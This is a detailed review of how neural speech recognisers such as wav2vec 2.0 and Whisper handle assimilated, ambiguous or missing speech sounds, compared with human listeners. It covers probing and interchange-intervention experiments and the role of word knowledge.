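Four of the combinations reproduced the human pattern, with more compensation for place in the English version and more for voicing in the French one. All four combined an acoustic model that took account of neighbouring sounds with at least some information about how common the sounds were. The acoustic model with one pattern per phoneme compensated more for place in both languages, whichever language model it was paired with. A recogniser can therefore reproduce this behaviour without stored words or an explicit rule.

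This doesn't show that a recogniser with a vocabulary wouldn't use it. The test was also poorly suited to detecting lexical repair. Jiang and colleagues chose the threshold for a "yes" that best separated normal words from unviable ones, which in effect tuned each recogniser to reject "clea[m] spoon".

They also found an awkward difference between the recordings when they cut the words out of the sentences and compared the raw acoustic measurements, without a recogniser. The index for English place assimilation was 0.66, meaning that the "clea[m]" from before "pan" was already closer to "clean" than the one from before "spoon" was, although the speaker had been told to pronounce a full [m] in both.

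Jiang and colleagues suggest that their measurement windows may have included a little of the next consonant. The speaker may also have left a trace of the /n/ where assimilation came naturally. People who heard the cut-out words didn't benefit from any such trace, but a neural network might.

### wav2vec 2.0 on the same recordings

Jiang and colleagues expected that neural networks, which take in more context, might compensate without a separate language model. Pouw and colleagues tested this with the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks. They used the English place recordings, with three per target word in each condition. They defined the compensation rate as the percentage of transcripts with the intended consonant.

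Pouw and colleagues published every transcript. The intended consonant is there in 36 of the 48 viable recordings (75 percent), 19 of the 48 unviable ones (40 percent) and 47 of the 48 unchanged ones (98 percent). This count includes "then leaflet" for "thi[m] leaflet", where the model got the consonant right and the vowel wrong, but excludes "wept" for "we[p]". The words behaved very differently from one another:

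| Recordings with the intended consonant, out of three | Words |
|---|---|
| All three in both contexts | clean, own, green |
| Two in both contexts | thin, wet |
| None in either context | tan, plain, sad |
| More in the viable context | lean, mad, red (3 against 0); great, sweet (3 against 1); fat, bad (3 against 2); fun (2 against 0) |

"Clean", the standard example of the effect, doesn't show it. The model wrote "clean" before "spoon" just as reliably as before "pan".

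Across the whole set, however, the next sound clearly affects recognition. The model recognised eight words better in the viable context, eight equally well in both, and none worse. If context had no effect, all eight differences would go in the same direction only about once in 128 times.

Neither the lexical nor the phonological account fits on its own. Looking for the nearest word does not explain why "ma[b] brother" is transcribed as "mad brother" but "ma[b] daughter" as "mab daughter", and reversing assimilation does not explain "clean spoon".

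Lexical repair would explain "clean spoon", and it could also explain why the model wrote "wept" for "we[p]" and always wrote "playing" for "plai[ng]". Pouw and colleagues point out that the model might instead be undoing a different change in pronunciation, since people often drop the /t/ of "wept" and shorten the vowel of "playing". The repair is also not very reliable, since most of the 29 failures in unviable contexts were non-words such as "greak", "sweek" and "leam".

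The model may instead have learned common pairs of words, as the correlation of 0.40 with word-pair frequency suggests. This may help explain "own choice", which occurs 160 times in the fine-tuning transcripts. But it doesn't explain why viable contexts had the higher rate, because only 6 of the 16 pairs in each condition occur in the transcripts, and the unviable pairs are more common, with 209 occurrences against 100.

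The recordings themselves are harder to rule out as an explanation. The compensation index for these transcripts is (36 − 19)/(47 − 19), or 0.61, which is no higher than the 0.66 that Jiang and colleagues got from the raw sound. The two figures come from different measures, so they aren't strictly comparable, but some of wav2vec 2.0's preference for viable contexts could come from the [m] itself. An experimenter could settle this by splicing the same recording of "lea[m]" before both "back" and "shape", so that any difference between the transcripts had to come from the next word.

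### How certain is the 40 percent?

Pouw and colleagues put a 95 percent Wilson interval around each rate. For a proportion $p$ from $n$ independent observations, it is

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z$ = 1.96. For the unviable recordings, $p$ is 19/48, or 0.396, and $n$ is 48. The top line is then 0.436 ± 0.144 and the bottom line is 1.080, which gives an interval from 27 to 54 percent.

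This interval is too narrow because the three recordings of each word are not independent. In the unviable condition, the model recovered the consonant in either all three carriers or none for 10 of the 16 words. If the recordings were independent and each had a 40 percent chance of success, one would expect this for only four or five words.

A simple correction is to calculate one rate per word and treat the 16 rates as the data. Their average is still 40 percent, but the interval now runs from about 18 to 61 percent. The experiment therefore gives only a rough estimate of how often wav2vec 2.0 would repair other English words in an unviable context. The comparison between contexts is more reliable, because each word appears in both and serves as its own control.

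### When the changed form is also a word

If lexical repair contributed to these results, the model should compensate less when the altered form is already a word and needs no repair. Pouw and colleagues tested this with 38 pairs of words from a 2001 experiment by Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson, including "run" and "rum", "cat" and "cap", "road" and "rogue", and "phone" and "foam". In the ambiguous "ru[m] picks you up", the speaker could mean either "run" or "rum". Its unviable counterpart is "ru[m] does you good", where the speaker has no reason to close the lips before the [d] of "does".

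The original experiment measured how quickly 83 British listeners recognised a written word. As the spoken "ru[m]" ended, either "run" or "rum" appeared on a screen for a fifth of a second, and the listener pressed a button to say whether it was a real word. A faster response to "run" suggested the listener had considered that word. The model again wrote transcripts.

The model compensated much less often than it did for the non-words, in both contexts. It usually wrote the word that matched the sound, and without a helpful sentence beforehand, the average probability it gave the intended consonant was only 0.17. It still compensated somewhat more often in viable contexts, but the difference was smaller than before, and 38 recordings are too few to measure a small difference precisely. For example, if the model compensated in 8 of the 38, the confidence interval for its compensation rate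 would run from 11 to 36 percent.

The drop is good evidence that lexical knowledge contributed to the earlier rates. The consonants changed in the same kinds of ways in both sets, and the main difference was that "rum" is a word and "cleam" is not. General knowledge of English sound patterns wouldn't be enough to reject "cleam", because it is as pronounceable as "cream" or "gleam". The change of speaker probably didn't cause the drop, because repeating the experiment with one speaker for both sets gave very similar results.

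A model could know a lot about assimilation and still produce these low rates. Suppose that speakers turn a final /n/ into a full [m] in one case out of ten before [p], and that "run" and "rum" are equally common. If speakers intend each word 100 times before "picks", a listener hears "ru[m]" 110 times, and only 10 of these are "run". The best guess is therefore "rum", even for a listener who understands assimilation perfectly. For "clea[m] pan", the best guess is always "clean", because "cleam" isn't a word. A listener who knows both how assimilation works and which words exist can therefore have a high rate in one experiment and a low rate in the other.

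Human listeners also favoured "rum" when nothing earlier in the conversation suggested "run". An earlier sentence that suggested "run" changed this preference in people but not in wav2vec 2.0.

Pouw and colleagues conclude that the model "rarely compensates" when the context doesn't allow assimilation. This fits the sentences with "rum", but not "clea[m] spoon" and the other non-words, where the model compensated in two recordings out of five. Even the lower bound of the wider interval is 18 percent. Kirby and colleagues summarise the finding more accurately, writing that the model compensates more often in viable contexts than in unviable ones.

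### Where [m] turns into /n/

To find where in the network the change happens, Pouw and colleagues trained probes on TIMIT, a collection of sentences read by 630 speakers of American English. Each layer had one probe for each of the six kinds of assimilation in the recordings, such as one to distinguish /n/ from /m/ and another to distinguish /d/ from /b/. They then applied the probes to the frame where the model had output the assimilated consonant.

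When the model wrote "m", the probes favoured /m/ in almost every layer. When it wrote "n" for a spoken [m], the probes favoured /m/ in the early and middle layers and /n/ in the later ones. For an unchanged /n/, they favoured /n/ throughout. The results were always less clear in the first two layers, because the probes were less accurate there. Results for the other consonants were similar.

The result at the last layer is no surprise, because Pouw and colleagues had sorted the recordings by the letter the model wrote, which depends directly on that layer. The early layers are more informative. If the model had written "n" because the recording contained strong traces of an /n/, the probes should have leaned towards /n/ from the start. Instead, the network seems to represent the consonant first as it was spoken and only later as the speaker intended it.

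Pouw and colleagues repeated the analysis with a version of wav2vec 2.0 that had only been pretrained. The results were similar except in the final layers, where the probabilities for the different kinds of recording came together instead of moving apart. The researchers suggest that these layers return to representing the input closely because the pretraining task requires it. The similar results in the earlier layers mean that some of the shift towards /n/ may begin without any training on text. But this evidence is weak, because the fine-tuned model's shift is clearest in the final layers, where the two versions differ.

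### Swapping "packet" into "leaflet"

To find out what causes the change, Pouw and colleagues used *interchange interventions*, copying part of the network's activity from one recording into another.

The method depends on how a transformer layer works. Each frame has a list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, and each layer's components add to it. *Attention heads* bring in information from other frames, while a multilayer perceptron, or *MLP*, processes one frame at a time. The 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 has 12 heads and one MLP per layer, or 156 components.

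The main example was the pair "thi[m] packet" and "thi[m] leaflet". The model had transcribed one as "thin packet" and the other as "thim leaflet". The procedure was as follows:

1. Run the model on "thi[m] packet" and save the output of every component in every frame.
2. Run it on "thi[m] leaflet", but replace the output of one component, in a chosen stretch of frames, with the saved output from "packet".
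3. Let the rest of the network continue as usual, so that later layers respond to the change.
4. At the frame where the model had written "m", subtract the probability of "m" from the probability of "n". A positive result means that the transcript has changed from "thim" to "thin".
5. Repeat with each of the other components, and with other stretches of frames.

The researchers tried intervening on six stretches of frames. Three were in "thi[m]": the single frame in which the model output the consonant, that frame with three more on each side, and the whole word. The other three were the equivalent stretches in the following word, centred on the [p] of "packet" or the [l] of "leaflet". With 156 components, there were 936 interventions for each pair of recordings.

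Replacing the output of an MLP in layers 1 to 5 changed "thim" to "thin" when the replacement covered the seven frames around the [l]. Replacing only the central frame was not enough, and replacing all of "leaflet" had no greater effect than replacing the seven frames. In layers 6 to 12, replacing MLP outputs in "leaflet" no longer worked, but replacing them in "thi[m]" did. By those layers, information about the next consonant had apparently reached the frames of the [m].

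An MLP can't move information between frames, so attention heads must do this. Head 3 in layer 4 and head 2 in layer 5 stood out, because replacing the output of either one in "thi[m]" was enough to produce "thin".

To see what information these heads were using, Pouw and colleagues replaced only their value vectors, which contain what a head takes from each frame. Replacing the value vectors around the [l] had a similar effect to replacing the head's whole output in "thi[m]", and again, replacing those in the rest of the word had no additional effect. The likely sequence is that early layers register whether the next consonant is a [p] or an [l], the two heads carry this information to the frames of the [m], and later layers turn the [m] into an /n/ if the consonant was a [p].

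It makes sense that one speech sound is enough, because whether a speaker assimilates an /n/ depends on where in the mouth the next consonant is made, not on the rest of "packet". The recognisers that Jiang and colleagues built also needed only adjacent sounds. According to *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, a single frame from the middle of a speech sound carries information about that sound and its immediate neighbours, but little about more distant sounds. That analysis covered the 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 and two similar models, all without fine-tuning.

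However, the swap replaced slightly more than one sound. Seven frames cover about 145 milliseconds, and in "leaflet" they include two frames that the model labelled "E", which are part of the vowel.

There is some evidence that the next consonant affects people just as quickly. In 2003 Mitterer and Blomert measured the brain activity of Dutch listeners who heard *tuinbank* ("garden bench") pronounced as "tui[m]bank" and *tuinstoel* ("garden chair") as "tui[m]stoel". The response at the start of the second part of the word indicated that listeners perceived the [m] differently depending on whether a [b] or an [s] followed. Pouw and colleagues suggest playing people gradually longer pieces of the second word to find out how much of it they need. The same test would be easy to run on a model and would check the result of the interventions without altering the network. If the consonant is enough,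 the model should already output "thin" when given "thi[m] p".

### How far the interventions generalise

Pouw and colleagues repeated the analysis on several other pairs but don't say how many. The MLPs followed the same pattern each time, with early ones mattering at the next consonant and later ones at the assimilated consonant. The attention heads varied more, so the two that carried the information in "thi[m] packet" are not a general mechanism for assimilation. The researchers leave open whether the network has one. They replaced one component at a time, so they could have missed heads that only have an effect together.

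The model's transcription of "thi[m]" wasn't especially stable. It wrote "thim leaflet" in only one of the three carrier sentences. In the others it wrote "thin leaf let" and "then leaflet", although the next consonant was an [l] every time. Something else about those recordings must have led it to write "n".

The method also requires a pair in which the model recovered the consonant in the viable context but not in the unviable one. Of the 48 possible pairs with the same target word and carrier sentence, 19 meet this condition. None of the pairs with "clean" do, so the interventions can't explain why the model wrote "clean spoon".

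Swapping activity between the two recordings can't measure lexical repair in "thi[m] packet". Both recordings contain "thi[m]", so the swap leaves any pull towards the real word "thin" unchanged. It shows that the [p] can change what the model writes, but not how much the existence of the word "thin" had already contributed. To measure that contribution, a researcher could replace the activity for the beginning of "clea[m]" with activity from a syllable such as "snee[m]", since neither "sneem" nor "sneen" is a word. If the model then stopped writing "n" before "spoon", this would be direct evidence of lexical repair inside the network.

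The researchers also describe copying activity only from the viable recording into the unviable one. This shows which components are enough to produce an "n", but not which ones are necessary. Glazer and colleagues, who used the same kind of swap on Whisper, combined it with *ablation*, which sets a component's output to zero. If wav2vec 2.0 still wrote "thin packet" with both of the important heads set to zero, that would mean it has another route for the same information.

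The copied activity may also contain information about more than the next consonant. The frames for the [p] receive some information from other frames before the first MLP processes them, so they could hold traces of the "thi[m]" that came before "packet". There is therefore still a small chance that the explanation based on the recordings is right. Splicing the same "thi[m]" onto both following words would rule that out.

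### What later work adds

Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of assimilation experiments on a newer model. Pouw and colleagues briefly tried Whisper and report that it generally compensated more than wav2vec 2.0, but they don't give the version, the rates or a breakdown by context. A higher rate could mean that Whisper has learned more about assimilation, or that its decoder is more likely to replace a non-word with a word. Only comparing the rates in viable and unviable contexts would distinguish these explanations.

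*Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* is the closest study of another change in pronunciation. Many English speakers drop the last consonant of a word like "test". The study examined this in recordings of 156 speakers of African American English, for whom speech recognisers make more errors. Probes on Whisper's encoder and on a wav2vec 2.0 model without fine-tuning detected with high accuracy whether the speaker had dropped the consonant.

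In the more relevant test, the researchers checked whether an /n/ left over from "nt" differs from one left over from "nd". They trained a probe on the remaining /n/ alone and tested it on words that speakers had pronounced in full. They conclude that the shortened forms keep cues to the missing consonant, so the models don't treat the change as a simple deletion.

The recordings are of natural speech, which is an advantage over recordings of a speaker told to say "clea[m] spoon". But the cues could come from a trace of the /t/ or /d/, or from the rest of the word, which the embedding may reflect because the models processed whole utterances. The researchers used different speakers for training and testing, but they don't say whether they also used different words. A probe that had learned to recognise "and" could therefore have passed the test without having learned anything about how speakers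 shorten words. Limiting each word to 100 recordings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Pouw and colleagues also propose extending their work by training a probe to detect whether a whole word, such as "clean", is present in "clea[m] pan" and in "clea[m] spoon". This would be closer to what the listeners did, and it would work on a model that has never seen text. It could show whether pretraining is enough for place assimilation, although pretraining is apparently not enough for Mandarin tones.

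## Does a model use its knowledge of words to identify sounds?

In experiments by Pouw and colleagues, wav2vec 2.0 transcribed a clearly pronounced "clea[m]" as "clean", probably helped by its knowledge of real words. Psychologists more often study the effect of word knowledge using ambiguous or missing sounds, where listeners need the help. Three such experiments are well known, and researchers have tried versions of all three on neural networks.

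### Three effects in people

William Ganong published the first of these effects in 1980. He made a series of sounds ranging from /g/ to /k/ and put it before both "iss" and "ift". "Kiss" and "gift" are words, but "giss" and "kift" aren't. Listeners reported sounds near the middle of the range as /k/ more often before "iss" and as /g/ more often before "ift".

The second effect is phonemic restoration. In 1970 Richard Warren replaced a speech sound in the word "legislatures" with a cough, and nearly all of his listeners said that no sound was missing. People notice the gap when the experimenter leaves silence there instead of noise. Arthur Samuel found that the illusion is stronger in words than in pseudowords, and stronger when more than one word would fit. For example, listeners restore the first sound of "_egion", which could be "legion" or "region", more readily than the first sound of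 "_esion", which can only be "lesion".

In the third experiment, listeners learn from words how to interpret a speaker's unusual pronunciation. Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2003) played Dutch listeners a sound halfway between /f/ and /s/. One group heard it at the end of words that normally end in /f/, such as *witlof* ("chicory"), and another heard it at the end of words that normally end in /s/, such as *naaldbos* ("pine forest"). The listeners only had to say whether each item was a word. Afterwards they classified sounds on a continuum from "ef" to "es", and the first group reported /f/ more often than the second. A group that had heard the ambiguous sound in pseudowords showed no such shift, so the other groups must have learned from the words what the sound was. Psychologists call this lexically guided retuning. It may help people understand unfamiliar accents, for example when a Mandarin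 speaker's "lemonade" sounds like "lemonate".

### Does the word change what people hear, or only what they report?

According to one theory, knowing the word "gift" changes how a listener represents the sound before "ift". In TRACE, a computer model that McClelland and Elman published in 1986, units for sounds and units for words are active at the same time and influence each other. The sounds of "ift" partly activate "gift", and "gift" then strengthens the unit for /g/.

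Norris, McQueen and Cutler argued in 2000 that information only needs to flow upwards, from sounds to words. In their account, knowledge of words influences the listener's decision about which phoneme to report, but doesn't change the earlier analysis of the sound.

Both theories predict Ganong's result. Massaro and Cohen's formula for /l/ and /r/ would describe it too, with $C$ as the support the rest of the word gives to one of the two sounds. The formula combines two sources of information and gives the same result whether the listener combines them early or late.

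Samuel designed a version of phonemic restoration that comes closer to separating the theories. Half of the recordings have noise added to a speech sound, and the other half have noise in place of the sound. Listeners say which kind they heard. If they truly hear the missing sound, the two kinds should be hard to tell apart. The measure is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is how often listeners answer "added" when the speech sound is there, $F$ is how often they give that answer when it is missing, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In an invented example, listeners answer "added" for 70 percent of the intact pseudowords and 30 percent of the damaged ones, so $d'$ is 0.52 + 0.52, or about 1.05. Suppose that for words the figures are 80 and 60 percent. Then $d'$ falls to 0.59, and the two kinds of recording have become harder to tell apart. If a familiar word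 merely made people readier to say that nothing was missing, both figures would rise, perhaps to 85 and 50 percent, and $d'$ would hardly change.

Samuel's listeners did find the two kinds harder to distinguish in words, which favours TRACE. In 1997 he reported that restored sounds could also shift the boundary between /b/ and /d/ afterwards, as real sounds do when people hear them repeatedly. A guess about the missing sound shouldn't have that effect. McQueen, Cutler and Norris failed to replicate the result with Dutch words in 1999.

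### What could a network's layers add?

Researchers can inspect a neural network layer by layer, which they can't do with the stages of human listening. TRACE predicts that the Ganong effect should appear before the output, so Dawid looked for it in each layer.

Such a test can't detect feedback in wav2vec 2.0, because the model has none. Each layer passes its results to the next, and no layer receives anything from a later one. But attention covers the whole recording, so a middle layer can bring information about "ift" into the frames of the ambiguous consonant. If the consonant's embedding then moved towards /g/, word knowledge would have changed the representation of a sound without feedback from words to sounds. This would show that such a change doesn't require feedback, though people might still use it.

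An effect that appeared only in the last layer would be equally hard to interpret, because nobody has established which layer, if any, corresponds to which stage of human listening.

Whisper's decoder uses the encoder's output but sends nothing back during transcription, so in TRACE's sense Whisper is no more interactive than wav2vec 2.0. Knowledge of words could have reached the encoder only during training. Dawid calls Whisper interactive because its encoder and decoder were trained together, so that errors in the transcripts shaped the encoder too. Norris and colleagues made a similar distinction for people in 2003. They accepted that words feed back to sounds when listeners learn, as in retuning, but denied that this happens during recognition.

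### The Ganong effect in wav2vec 2.0

There seems to be no peer-reviewed test of the Ganong effect on wav2vec 2.0 or Whisper. Dawid cites *Attention-LSTM autoencoder simulation for phonotactic learning from raw audio input* (Tan and Do, 2025) as one parallel between networks and human listeners. That study simulates how a learner could pick up the phonotactic pattern of where English speakers aspirate their consonants (the puff of air after the /p/ of "pin", which "spin" lacks), but it doesn't test knowledge of words.

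Dawid's own experiment, for a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, measures embedding similarity in the fine-tuned 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 for only two continua, "dash" to "tash" and "dask" to "task". If the model uses its knowledge of words, it should treat more of the ambiguous sounds as /d/ before "ash" than before "ask".

In the last layer, the midpoints of the two curves were 0.74 of a step (about 7 milliseconds of voice onset time) apart in the predicted direction. But layer 11 showed a shift in the opposite direction, and none of the earlier layers showed a clear shift of the whole curve. Dawid concludes that the evidence for the effect is limited.

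Even the shift in the last layer may not come from knowledge of words. With only two continua, any acoustic difference between "ash" and "ask" could produce it, and listeners use later sounds to identify earlier ones even in non-words. In Elbanna and McDermott's *A Model of Continuous Speech Recognition Reveals the Role of Context*, people transcribed non-words, and a network matched their phoneme judgements best when it had access to the sounds before and after each phoneme. A convincing Ganong test would need dozens of continua, so that acoustic differences between particular syllables averaged out.

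Measuring the model's output would also help. Ganong's listeners chose a consonant, whereas Dawid compared embeddings. A forced choice between "D" and "T", based on the probabilities wav2vec 2.0 gives them, would match the human task more closely.

Dawid's clearest result is that the encoder of Whisper small had sharper categories than wav2vec 2.0, with similarity to /t/ changing more steeply along the continuum. Going by the average slopes, the middle 80 percent of the change took about 6 steps in Whisper and 7.5 in wav2vec 2.0. However, the wav2vec 2.0 model had not been fine-tuned, so only Whisper had learned from text. That may explain the difference, which provides little evidence about knowledge of particular words.

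### Retuning a network

The retuning experiments predate wav2vec 2.0. In *Visualizing Phoneme Category Adaptation in Deep Neural Networks*, Scharenborg, Tiesmeyer and colleagues (2018) further trained a neural speech recogniser on a few recordings with a sound between /l/ and /r/. This ambiguous sound replaced the /l/ in words in one version of the extra training and the /r/ in the other.

The network then classified the ambiguous sound more often as /l/ or as /r/, depending on the words it had been exposed to. People's categories shift in the same direction. Scharenborg and colleagues also found that the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, had changed along with the output layer. They suggest that when people retune their categories, a level of representation between the raw sound and the phoneme might change too.

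A follow-up paper, *The Time-Course of Phoneme Category Adaptation in Deep Neural Networks* (Ni, Hasegawa-Johnson and Scharenborg, 2019), examined how quickly this happens. The researchers supplied the ambiguous examples four at a time. The first four produced most of the shift, and further examples added little. They compare this to human listeners, who also adapt quickly.

An important weakness of the comparison is that the network's examples had labels. Nobody told the human listeners that the last sound of "witlo_" was an /f/, so they had to work it out from knowing the word *witlof*. The network received the answer with each recording and was trained to give it. The result therefore shows that a few labelled examples can move a network's category boundary and that the change reaches the hidden layers, but not that the network used its own knowledge of words to identify the sound.

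A researcher could copy the human experiment more closely with a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 by playing it words with the ambiguous sound, then training it further on its own transcripts instead of the correct ones. If the model transcribed a word ending in a sound halfway between /l/ and /r/ as "legal", the training label would have come from its knowledge of that word. Pseudowords would serve as the control, as they did for the Dutch listeners.

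Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 don't change their weights while transcribing, so in ordinary use they can't retune the way the 2018 network did. They might still adjust to a speaker within one recording. A researcher could test this by putting the exposure words and a test syllable in the same file and checking whether the earlier words change how the model classifies the syllable. No published study seems to have tried either test.

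### Removing a consonant from "taxonomy"

The most detailed evidence comes from phonemic restoration. Gessinger and colleagues used recordings that Mattys, Barden and Samuel had made for a 2014 experiment on listeners. Each item has four or five syllables, and the last syllable starts with the target sound, which is [m], [n], [l] or [r]. Each word has a matching pseudoword, such as "nastonomy" for "taxonomy" or "jottekular" for "molecular". The article's text mentions 30 words and 30 pseudowords, but its lists and results contain 60 of each.

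There were five versions of every item:

- the clean recording
- the target sound with noise of equal strength added
- the same noise in place of the target sound
- silence in place of the target sound, over the same stretch of time
- silence over a slightly shorter stretch, which leaves traces of the target in the neighbouring sounds

The first three came from the 2014 experiment, and Gessinger and colleagues made the two with silence. They played all the recordings to two large models trained on transcribed speech. One was a 24-layer wav2vec 2.0, pretrained on 60,000 hours of audio and fine-tuned on 960 hours. The other was Whisper large-v3.

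The researchers then averaged the embeddings over the target sound and used three probes, trained on other recordings, to predict its place of articulation, manner and voicing. For the missing [m] of "taxonomy", the correct predictions are that the speaker closes the lips, air flows through the nose, and the vocal folds vibrate. If the probes predict these features when the recording contains only noise or silence in place of the [m], the network must have filled in the sound from its surroundings.

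The published tables list what the probes identified in a high-performing layer of each model. Readers can use them to count how many times out of 60 all three probes were right.

| Version of the target sound | wav2vec 2.0, words | wav2vec 2.0, pseudowords | Whisper, words | Whisper, pseudowords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Noise added | 51 | 42 | 54 | 55 |
| Shorter silence | 53 | 48 | 38 | 42 |
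| Longer silence | 37 | 22 | 25 | 24 |
| Replaced by noise | 21 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Wav2vec 2.0 did better on words than on pseudowords in every damaged version, while Whisper's encoder did about equally well on both. The full statistical analysis across all layers supports this. For place of articulation in wav2vec 2.0, the difference between words and pseudowords was 0.61 in log odds, so the odds of a correct answer were about 1.8 times as high for words ($e^{0.61} \approx 1.8$). If the probe were right for 60 percent of the pseudowords, it would be right for about 73 percent of the words. The advantage was larger for manner, at 2.5 times the odds, and too small to be statistically significant for voicing.

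Whisper's corresponding ratio for place was 1.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.85 to 1.36. Its encoder probably doesn't have as large a word advantage as wav2vec 2.0, but it could have a small one.

### Is it really word knowledge?

The 1.8 is an average over all five versions, including the clean recordings, which need no restoration. Gessinger and colleagues didn't test whether the advantage depends on the kind of damage, but the counts suggest that it does. The advantage was largest when the target sound was completely missing and smaller when the recording still contained the sound or traces of it, as one would expect if the network uses the word to fill in the sound.

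These counts are harder to interpret because [n] is the most common consonant in conversational English and one of the most common in the probes' training recordings. A network or probe that defaults to [n] when the evidence is unclear will often be correct by chance. With the longer silence, the probes on Whisper's encoder correctly identified all 34 missing [n] sounds, but they also labelled 19 of the 86 other sounds as [n].

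The contrast between words and pseudowords is clearer without [n]. When noise replaced the sound, the probes on wav2vec 2.0 identified 9 of the other 43 sounds in words and none in pseudowords. With the longer silence, they identified 21 in words and 7 in pseudowords. The probes on Whisper identified none in words or pseudowords with noise, and 8 in words and 7 in pseudowords with silence. The advantage for words in wav2vec 2.0 is therefore not just due to a bias toward a common consonant, although these counts come from a single layer.

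It is less clear that the network recognised whole words. Each pseudoword shares its last two syllables with a real word, but its beginning can be quite unlike English words, as in "kwamsholtiveness" (for "vindictiveness") or "gobflominal" (for "abdominal"). A network that had learned only which sequences of three or four sounds are common would therefore also do better on the real words. Pseudowords built entirely from common sequences could test this. If the network still did better on real words, knowledge of words would be the better explanation.

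The study also can't show whether wav2vec 2.0 acquired the advantage during pretraining or fine-tuning, because the model tested had been through both. Pretraining on hidden stretches of speech resembles the restoration task, which may explain why wav2vec 2.0 generally did better than Whisper. Gessinger and colleagues suggest repeating the test on the version without fine-tuning. If that version also did better on words, the network would have learned something about words without seeing any text.

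### Why noise is worse than silence

Both models had the most difficulty when noise replaced the sound. All three probes did significantly worse with noise than with silence over the same stretch, whereas in people, noise makes it possible to restore the missing sound.

The models' mistakes help to explain the difference. With noise in the gap, 74 percent of wav2vec 2.0's mistakes and 56 percent of Whisper's were fricatives, hissing consonants such as /f/ and /s/. With the longer silence, the most common mistakes were plosives, consonants such as /t/ and /d/ that begin with a brief silence. Gessinger and colleagues conclude that the models tend to mistake the noise for a speech sound. People hear it as a separate sound covering the speech.

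In pretraining wav2vec 2.0, the training program replaces the hidden frames with a fixed marker, so the network can learn to ignore them and use the rest. A burst of noise has no such marker, so the network has to distinguish it from speech, and a short hiss in the middle of a word could reasonably be a fricative. This doesn't fully explain why silence is easier than noise, since silence has no marker either. Gessinger and colleagues say the reason remains unclear.

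The comparison with people is somewhat indirect, because Warren's and Samuel's listeners judged whether a sound was missing, while the probes identified which sound it was. A person who hears a silent gap in "taxono_y" knows that something is missing but could probably still name the /m/, so the models' good performance with silence is compatible with human behaviour. When noise replaces a sound, listeners often can't tell the recording from one in which the sound is still there. The models differ from people here. The probes on wav2vec 2.0 identified the sound in 51 words when noise covered it but in only 21 when noise replaced it, so the two kinds of recording remained quite different inside the network.

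A closer copy of Samuel's test would train a classifier on the embeddings to tell "added" from "replaced", then calculate $d'$ for words and pseudowords. It should also include fricatives, which people restore best because these sounds resemble the noise. However, a model that mistook every noise for an /s/ would also appear to restore a missing /s/ perfectly. The nasals and liquids in the existing study don't have this problem.

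### Is Whisper's word knowledge in its decoder?

Gessinger and colleagues point out that Whisper resembles non-native listeners in one respect. In an experiment with the same words and pseudowords, Japanese speakers restored missing English sounds about as well as native speakers did, but whether the item was a word made no difference to them. The study examined only Whisper's encoder, so this resemblance does not show that Whisper knows English words as a learner does. The decoder produces words and parts of words rather than stretches of sound, so it has no embedding of the [m] for a probe to read.

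There is some direct evidence that the two models use such knowledge in different places. Gessinger and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues on French words that sound alike but have different spellings. In wav2vec 2.0, the information needed to choose the spelling was mostly in the intermediate encoder layers. In Whisper, it was in the decoder and in the connections through which the decoder reads the encoder's output.

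Another explanation, from Gessinger and colleagues, is that pseudowords may be less unusual for Whisper than for a model that outputs letters, because Whisper's tokens are often parts of words and pseudowords also consist of familiar parts. But many common words are single tokens in Whisper, whereas wav2vec 2.0 outputs only letters, so one could equally have predicted the opposite result.

Whisper's encoder does represent some information about words, however. Glazer and colleagues trained probes on the encoder of Whisper large-v3 to distinguish spoken words from two categories, such as fruits and clothes. Average accuracy across 66 pairs of categories reached 85.6 percent in the last layer, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The general sound of a word doesn't indicate whether it names a fruit. But if the test words also appeared in the probes' training data, the probes could have learned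 what each word sounds like, which requires less of the encoder.

When the same researchers gave the decoder the output of encoder layer 26, it transcribed a sentence that began "Yes, I need repose" as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." The decoder had apparently received enough information to identify the first few words and completed the sentence with likely ones. It could presumably fill in a missing [m] in the same way.

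Whole transcripts suggest that a model does use its knowledge of words to identify sounds. In *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors*, Alderete, Hui and Mohan (2025) examined how WhisperX, a program that runs Whisper large-v2 on long recordings, transcribed 5,300 slips of the tongue from podcasts. When the slip changed a sound, as in "abit" for "about", the program wrote the intended word 81 percent of the time, the slip 2 percent of the time, and made other errors the remaining 17 percent. When the speaker said a different word, such as "username" for "password", the program wrote the intended word 43 percent of the time and the slip 31 percent.

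The 2 percent figure is uncertain because Alderete and colleagues sorted the transcripts with a program that was about 85 percent accurate, and a slip like "abit" has no standard spelling for it to match. The 81 percent figure is too large to be explained by sorting errors. But much of it could come from the context of the sentence rather than knowledge of the word, because the slips occurred in ordinary conversation. Speakers also often corrected themselves, so the audio often included the intended word as well. The difference between the two kinds of slip is consistent with a preference for real words, as with "cleam" and "rum", but a wrong word also preserves much less of the intended word's sound.

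Comparisons of the two models' transcripts weakly support the same conclusion. On the 190 clean recordings of *MondegreensEval*, the Whisper models replaced the spoken phrase with a more familiar one, such as "kiss the sky" for "kiss this guy", 16 or 17 times (8.4 to 8.9 percent). Wav2vec 2.0 did so 9 times (4.7 percent). These counts are small, and a model could favour the phrase "kiss the sky" without favouring any of its words.

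Wav2vec 2.0 still made 9 of these substitutions without a decoder or separate language model. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) gives further evidence that wav2vec 2.0's own layers are sensitive to vocabulary. The paper used the model to transcribe natural speech and tested how errors depended on a word's neighbours, the other words that sound similar. Neighbours had a stronger effect without an added language model than with one.

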